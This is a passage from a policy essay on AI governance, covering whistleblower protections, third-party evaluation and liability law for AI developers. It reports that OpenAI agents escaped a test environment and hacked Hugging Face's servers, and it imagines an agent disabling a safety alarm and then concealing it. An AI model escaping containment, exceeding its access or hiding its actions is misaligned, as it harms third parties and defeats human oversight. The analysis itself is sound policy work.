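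Auditors also need rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements, such as competence and impartiality, for the bodies that certify companies under the general AI management standard. It was not written for catastrophic risks, so an auditor who meets it might still be unable to judge a test of whether a model can build a weapon or deceive its developers.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatability is particularly hard at a company like Anthropic, where much of the evidence is confidential and METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret it. One remedy would be to give a second team of evaluators the same unredacted material and compare the two teams' conclusions. That would let the public judge how much a verdict depended on the evaluators,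 without exposing the company's secrets.

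## Protection for whistleblowers

An employer can protect its own whistleblowers without a licence, an auditor or a technical standard, by choosing not to punish or silence them. Of the measures left out of the three texts, this one is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the view that they omitted only what required the state.

### Why regulators need reports from staff

Most of the evidence about a frontier model's dangers stays inside the company that built it. Staff see failed tests, near misses and versions of the model that customers never use. A regulator can request records of these only if it knows they exist, and an outside evaluator such as METR needs the company's consent. An employee can tell officials which records to request.

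In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), says that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It says OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. All three writers campaign for AI whistleblowers, but if their chronology is right, the public could not rely on OpenAI to be the first to disclose such incidents.

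It is unclear whether American law would have protected an engineer who warned the government about a danger in an AI model before it was tested, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Private-sector workers rely on separate laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. Releasing a badly tested model often breaks no law, so an employee who warned about one might have had no protection.

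New York is an exception because its law also covers reports of danger to public health or safety. California's general law matters more for AI because so many developers have their headquarters there, but it covers only suspected violations of the law and excludes contractors.

### The idea in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues mentioned whistleblowers in only one sentence in the body of their paper, as the last of four ways for regulators to learn what developers were doing. They did not discuss which workers to protect, what those workers could report or what a court should do for someone who lost a job for reporting. By contrast, they wrote an appendix on how to define a frontier model. The consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and others that October also called for whistleblower protection but did not work out a scheme.

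Employment lawyers had done a great deal of work on whistleblower protection, though AI researchers had done little. Congress protected corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron fraud, and strengthened the rules for finance after the 2008 crisis. For decades, federal law had also protected government employees who reported a "substantial and specific" danger, so there was already a tested way to protect people who report risks that break no law. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 already protected workers who reported a danger to someone's health or safety. British officials may have seen nothing to add, although the companies reading their menu employed most of their staff in the United States.

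The voluntary texts included bounties and a safe harbour for outsiders who found flaws, but nothing similar for employees who did. The White House signatories made only a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", without specifying what powers the teams would get. Their insider threat detection programmes could even make staff more nervous about sharing information.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

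On 17 May 2024, four days before companies made the Seoul commitments, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The promise lasted for life, and staff could not reveal that they had made it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, declined to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

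Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. On 23 May, less than a week later and without a lawsuit or a new statute, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released them from the non-disparagement promise unless the promise was mutual.

The story broke too late to influence the Seoul text much. But the terms were older than the report, so a 2023 pledge to let staff speak about safety would have conflicted with agreements one signatory was using.

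In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from reporting to federal regulators. The commission's rules forbid companies from obstructing reports of securities violations. These rules could help an employee who thought OpenAI had misled investors, but they would be much less help to one who thought a model was dangerous.

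### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit began, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

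1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will set up an anonymous process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
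4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is by far the hardest for a company to accept. An employee may be wrong about a risk and still give valuable secrets to a competitor or useful details to an attacker. The signatories tried to meet this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, where one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. This does not settle who decides whether a process has failed. The first principle does not raise the same difficulty, because a former employee can criticise a company's approach to safety without revealing anything confidential.

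OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. An internal hotline meets only part of the second principle, since the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and independent experts.

The letter is good evidence that companies could have adopted this measure without waiting for the state to act. Its signatories had worked at the companies, and they asked for company commitments rather than a statute. All four principles could have gone into the Seoul text.

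### What a promise can and cannot do

Defenders of that view can reply that staff cannot enforce a promise. If a company pledges at a summit not to retaliate against whistleblowers and then fires one, that employee probably cannot sue over the pledge.

A company can voluntarily free people from gagging clauses by giving up its own right to sue them. OpenAI's former employees benefited from such a release without going to court. A company could also write a ban on retaliation into its employment contracts, which would let staff sue for breach of contract if it retaliated.

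The case for a statute is much stronger for dismissals, where the two sides may disagree about the reason. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A statute can help by changing who has to prove what, and a court can order the company to produce its records. Legal enforcement therefore makes protection against retaliation considerably better, but a company could have offered a weaker form in 2023.

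### Whistleblower clauses in later laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected employees who told the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing these risks. Including contractors mattered because developers often use them for red-teaming.

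After SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener again proposed whistleblower protections in SB 53, which began in early 2025 as a short bill about those protections and a public computing cluster. The protections in the final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), are narrower than those in SB 1047. Late amendments reduced the number of people they would cover, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

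SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation. The line between the two groups is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of a safety team. Neither reading protects contractors, unless a court treats a long-term contractor as an employee.

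The definition of "catastrophic" is also narrow. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A worker who expected a model to kill 40 people would not meet this definition, nor would one who expected hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents. An engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have needed reasonable cause to think that something far worse could follow.

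SB 53 helps staff more through its other duties than through its whistleblower provisions. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that quietly skips a test promised in its framework now violates state law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports the violation. Staff can therefore safely report a company for breaking the kind of promise made in Seoul.

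A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other staff from speaking up. These remedies are substantial, but the state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of the law's safety duties.

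Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter, though they need not share a report with a director or officer whom the employee accuses. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs "reasonable cause" for protection against retaliation, so someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could lose both anonymity and any claim under SB 53. The law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the person.

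Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the US Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any business that pays people for work, whether or not it trains frontier models. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, regardless of how many deaths it could cause.

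Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a worker would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and double the lost pay. Companies could not use contracts, including forced arbitration agreements, to avoid these rights. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had backed the bill. It gave restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. By June 2026 the bill had not left committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

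The European Union extended its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. Later amendments left that date in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, the people it protects include contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report.

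The EU directive lets people report through an internal channel or to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Neither the Californian bills nor the federal bill expressly protects disclosures to the public.

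The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. Staff and others with a professional connection to a developer can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to submit documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which can pass cases to the EU.

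The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law, so a danger that the AI Act does not address may fall outside it. It is unclear whether risks from models that a company uses only internally would count. The directive also requires a working relationship under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract could probably send a report to the AI Office but could not rely on the directive if fired for it.

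| | People covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers working on risk | Breaches of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | State officials, or an anonymous internal channel | Court orders against retaliation |
| SB 53 (in force) | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; other employees for legal violations only | Catastrophic risks and legal violations | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers or responsible colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
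| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with a substantial danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU directive (AI Act breaches from August 2026) | Almost anyone with a work connection to the company | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Reinstatement and back pay, with national variations |

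### Company policies

Companies began to make promises about whistleblowing after the events of May and June 2024. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In the same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to include an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and a ban on retaliation. It also said that any non-disparagement clause it used would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This covers most of the first "Right to Warn" principle. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

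Google DeepMind still had lifetime non-disparagement terms in staff contracts in November 2026, when employees petitioned to remove them. Google said it did not plan to enforce the terms against former employees, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relied on a Washington Post report. The company had begun to drop the terms from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. An employee quoted in the article thought an unenforceable clause could serve only to "intimidate people".

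These contracts give some support to the view that companies would have resisted. At least two of the seven original White House signatories used terms that a serious promise to protect whistleblowers would have forced them to change. But OpenAI dropped its terms within days of the first press report, so it evidently did not consider them essential. Lawmakers also kept a narrower form of whistleblower protection in SB 53 when they removed compulsory audits. Companies may have wanted to limit the protection without being determined to prevent it.

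Whistleblower protection was also developed enough to include, since legislators built it mostly from existing employment law. Governments may not have asked companies for it. The White House and Seoul texts deal mainly with models, and officials who thought of staff as a security risk could easily have overlooked their value as a source of information.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A later dispute at OpenAI exposed a gap in these protections. Two days after signing the September 2026 White House accord, which promised outside evaluation, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken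 too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not published details that would let outsiders judge this claim. The researchers feared that the firings would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

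SB 53 may not help the researchers much, even if they are right about the facts, because it protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and METR is none of these. The federal bill has the same gap. "Right to Warn" asked for protection when staff took concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which describes METR well. As companies give more evaluators access, lawmakers could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients, with a duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

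The Associated Press account that ABC News carried mentions no claim by the three under a whistleblower law, and there are no official figures yet on how often AI staff use the new protections. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on disclosures from covered employees. The report will cover only disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will exclude concerns that staff raise only inside their companies.

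## Liability for harm

Liability law determines who pays for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying should also make companies more careful. It already covered AI developers in 2023. Researchers and senators wanted to make claims against developers easier to win, but the White House, UK and Seoul texts did not increase what a company owed the people it harmed.

### What a victim must prove

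Suppose a chemical company lets an AI agent manage maintenance at one of its plants. The agent misclassifies a working pressure alarm as faulty and switches it off. A tank bursts, and the gas injures 300 people in a nearby town. A resident would probably sue the chemical company first, but she could also sue the AI model's developer. American law gives her three main ways to do so.

| Type of claim | What the resident must prove | How the developer might answer |
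|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury | It ran all the tests that a careful developer would run |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Developing or running the model is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused her injury | Millions of people use such models every day without an accident |
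| Product liability | The model is a product, it had a defect when the developer supplied it, and the defect caused her injury | It is a service, or the chemical company misused it |

In a negligence claim, a person harmed by an AI model has to show what the developer did wrong. That would require the company's internal records, and there is no settled standard for how much testing is enough. In his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, named the need to prove negligence as one of two main gaps in current law. Nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model and not be liable for the harm it causes.

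Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if rubble from a neighbour's blasting hits you, the neighbour has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions. The law reserves this rule for activities that are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in this category, but a court might hesitate to call such a widely used technology uncommon.

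In a product liability claim, the developer's care usually does not matter either, but the resident has to show a defect. Every copy of the model works the same way, so the defect would have to be in its design or warnings. In California, she could prove a design defect by showing that the model was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she could show that the design caused her injury, and the developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Courts in many other states expect the victim to identify a feasible safer design, such as one that stops the agent from disabling alarms without human approval.

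The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much liability depends on the type of claim. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. To prove negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that a careful company would have used better controls. A product liability claim fits poorly, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and had not supplied them to a customer. Strict liability for a dangerous activity fits best, if a court accepts that such testing is abnormally dangerous. Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts already have the legal rules they need to do so.

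### Proposals to make claims easier

The Future of Life Institute asked governments in April 2023 to make developers liable for harm. That November, in its position on a proposed EU directive, it argued that people harmed by AI deserve compensation and that liability changes the incentives of those who make and use AI (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The institute wanted strict liability for general-purpose and high-risk AI, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, made a narrower proposal to the US Senate. It wanted developers and deployers to be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, harm involving certain high-risk weapons, and malicious use of stolen models or openly released weights.

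Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and an AI company might claim the same protection for what its model writes. In June 2023, five weeks before the first White House commitments, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to deny generative AI this protection. The bill would also let people sue in federal or state court over harm from such models, as Axios' *First look* (2023) reported. Blumenthal called it "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, published by Hawley's office.

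Their licensing framework that September, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, went further. They proposed that victims be able to sue when an AI system breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise, and that Congress legislate for new harms that existing law did not cover. The framework did not specify whether victims would have to prove negligence, which would probably matter more to the resident near the chemical plant than Section 230 would.

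In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (early 2024), Weil argued that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. A company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion accident has no additional financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion one. After human extinction, there would be no court and no one to sue. Strict liability alone does not solve this, because it changes what a victim must prove without increasing what a company can pay.

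### Extra damages for risks nobody could pay for

Weil proposes charging companies for the uninsurable risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Courts would add punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, to the award for that accident.

For illustration, suppose that releasing a certain model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is

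10⁻⁶ × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1 million.

The same release also carries a 1% chance of a smaller accident that arises from the same weakness. To make the company's expected payment equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would add

$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

to the damages for each smaller accident.

The extra damages change which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose the smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening and would do $5 million of damage, and the company could halve both risks for $400,000. With ordinary compensation, the company expects to pay $50,000, so the precaution saves it only $25,000. With the extra damages, it expects to pay 1% of $105 million, or $1.05 million. The precaution then saves $525,000, which is more than it costs, so the company has a good reason to adopt it.

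The company could also defeat the scheme by reducing only the risk of the smaller accident. For example, a filter might cut the chance of that accident from 1% to 0.1% but leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If the extra damages stay at $100 million, the company's expected bill falls to about $105,000, although the public is in almost as much danger as before. A court could raise the extra damages to $1 billion to compensate, but only if it knew how the filter had affected each risk.

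Weil recognised this problem, which he described as companies eliminating the "warning shots" without doing much about the catastrophe. He proposed that courts award the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If the agent at the chemical plant misread a sensor, the accident would be little evidence of a wider catastrophic risk, and a court would award little or no extra damages. The accident would be much better evidence of a model that could escape human control if the agent understood the danger but disabled the alarm to finish its task, and then hid what it had done.

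Courts would still have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in 100,000 rather than one in a million, the extra damages would be $1 billion rather than $100 million. Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of ten. Governments also have to make such estimates, at least implicitly, when they write safety rules, but a regulator can gather evidence over several years, whereas a jury hears one case.

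American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards should exceed nine times the compensation. In the example, the punitive damages are twenty times the compensation, $100 million against $5 million. The court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and Weil's damages would cover people who were put at risk but not harmed. A legislature could write this new purpose for punitive damages into law, but companies would certainly challenge it.

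Weil thinks the idea is worth the trouble because liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes this case in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators could take over. The two sides disagree more about how much a competent regulator could later do better than a court than about 2024, when there was hardly any regulation. Weil's argument resembles the one for a carbon tax, under which companies pay for the harm they do and find their own ways to reduce it. He worked primarily on climate law (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*).

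### Objections and replies

**Causation.** An AI model is rarely the only cause of an accident. The chemical company chose to let the agent control its alarms, another firm may have built the agent from the developer's model, and in misuse cases a criminal deliberately caused the harm. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have found the same information elsewhere. Legislators can help by requiring companies to disclose records, or by letting courts presume causation when the technology is too complex for a victim to explain. The problem is smaller when an agent causes harm that no user asked for, as at Hugging Face, because the developer cannot blame a criminal. But after a disaster that destroys records or involves many models, nobody may be able to establish whose model caused it.

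A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Character.ai, which runs a platform for chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy on 13 October 2026 after families sued it over the suicides of their children. It reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). A single award of the size in Weil's scheme could have taken all of that. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the cause.

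Weil's reply is compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave there, describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then charge developers for risk before an accident and have their own reasons to inspect them. But insurers may not want to cover AI. In late 2025, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some corporate policies. In 1957, Congress dealt with a similar reluctance to insure nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping their liability. A cap makes a risk insurable, but it also frees operators from liability for any harm above it, which is the problem Weil wanted to solve.

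**Open-weight models.** Since developers lose control of published weights, strict liability could make free release too risky for all but the largest companies. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) lists this among the policy's main drawbacks. Supporters can answer that developers should consider dangers before release if they cannot control them afterwards. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help with a mass-casualty weapon, but much less so for a university laboratory whose small model someone else modifies. American liability law might also have little effect on foreign developers with no assets in the United States, even if people there download their models.

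One objection to liability is that developers who bear all the harm from their models, but receive only part of the benefit, may hold back useful products. Kahn also suggested that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to sell the finished service itself. The usual reply is that car and drug manufacturers also create benefits they are not paid for, and still pay for defects. Liability at least lets a company release a risky product if it expects the product to be worth the cost, whereas a refused licence prevents the release. The objection is stronger for unpredictable damages, because a company cannot budget for them.

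### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, before any of the voluntary commitments existed. The directive would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to meet. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the system did, unless the company proved otherwise.

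According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, thought the AI Act was enough, although parts of it had yet to take effect. The AI Act requires companies to reduce risks but does not give injured people a general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, discussed the resulting gaps, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build,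 adapt and sell a system.

The EU has changed its product liability rules, which date from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

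If the chemical plant were in France, the injured resident could claim for her injuries from both the maker of the agent and the developer of a defective model inside it. The owner of a café that had to close for a week could not claim the lost income under the directive, which does not cover purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that an agent loses.

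The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which partly answers the objection about open models. But it would do little for a victim like Hugging Face, because it covers products on the market and not experiments inside a laboratory.

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and some of these will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who builds software, also notes that a company can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. That could matter a great deal for AI models, which developers change often.

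### American bills and penalties

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying.

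Only the Attorney General could have sued over these safety duties. The resident near the chemical plant would still have had to bring an ordinary tort claim, although a court might have treated a breach of the bill as evidence of negligence.

Companies disagreed about this part of the bill. Meta complained that developers of open models would be held responsible for what other people did with those models. Anthropic preferred something closer to liability than to detailed supervision. It asked legislators to drop most of the enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred and to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, which would also have reduced the state's power to act early.

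California's later law, SB 53, does not tie its penalties to the size of the harm or the cost of the model. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish its safety framework or to report a serious incident. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The money goes to the state, not to victims. The fine is better suited to enforcing disclosure than to making companies pay for accidents.

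Other state bills would change what happens in private lawsuits:

- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.
- A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers of certain powerful models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not users, if a human who acted as the model did would have been liable.
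- Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for very large disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The frontier law that Illinois enacted that year, SB 315, was a different bill.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. Foreign developers would need an American agent to receive lawsuits, and companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability. The act would settle whether software is a product, but proving a defect would still be difficult. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a separate right to sue over the misuse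 of personal data (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*).

Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Hawley was still asking for product liability standards at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. This position set him against much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

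Two other drafts appeared that autumn. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Why the texts left out injured strangers

In 2023 the same companies accepted some liability by contract. Microsoft announced in September that it would defend commercial Copilot customers against copyright claims over the output and pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customers had used its built-in filters. Google made a similar promise in October, and OpenAI in November.

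These indemnities helped sell the products, because corporate customers were worried about copyright suits and could take their business elsewhere. The companies could also set conditions and roughly estimate the cost. People living near a chemical plant have no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with, and the cost of injuring them has no obvious limit. Companies therefore had no commercial reason to offer them similar protection.

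AI companies could still have promised to pay for some of the harm their systems cause. In 1969, two years after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off Cornwall, seven oil companies launched an agreement under which tanker owners would clean up spills or repay governments that did so. The agreement capped what each owner would pay and lasted until the 1990s, when international treaties had largely replaced it. AI companies could similarly have set up a capped fund for victims of cyberattacks by their agents, or promised to carry a certain amount of insurance. New liability law was left out because it requires state power, but that doesn't explain why the companies didn't commit to a fund.

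Liability was left out of the commitments partly because some proposals were not ready. The extra damages Weil proposes were not ready for use in 2023 and still are not. But negligence and product liability were already well established, the European Commission had already drafted liability rules for AI, and a capped fund would have needed no new legal theory.

Resistance more likely explains the missing promise of compensation. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill shows that at least one signatory wanted less liability for the worst disasters, and Meta objected specifically to liability for other people's use of its models. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 suggests that the companies were not united in refusing. Views have also changed since then. Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks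 on their own. There is no public sign that any government asked for a compensation fund in 2023, and officials could reasonably have assumed that courts would deal with harm under existing law.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

In the first major test, Megan Garcia sued Character.ai in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its messages, and declined at that stage to rule that the messages were protected speech. Character.ai agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so her case will not produce a verdict on whether the design was defective.

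Cases against OpenAI have since become more important. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 for negligence and product liability. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the litigation group Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen suits against the company before adding four more in October 2026. California courts have combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding. One of the new suits accuses OpenAI of negligence over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon (Tech Justice Law, 2026). As of 1 December, it was still an open question whether the law makes OpenAI responsible for such deaths (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

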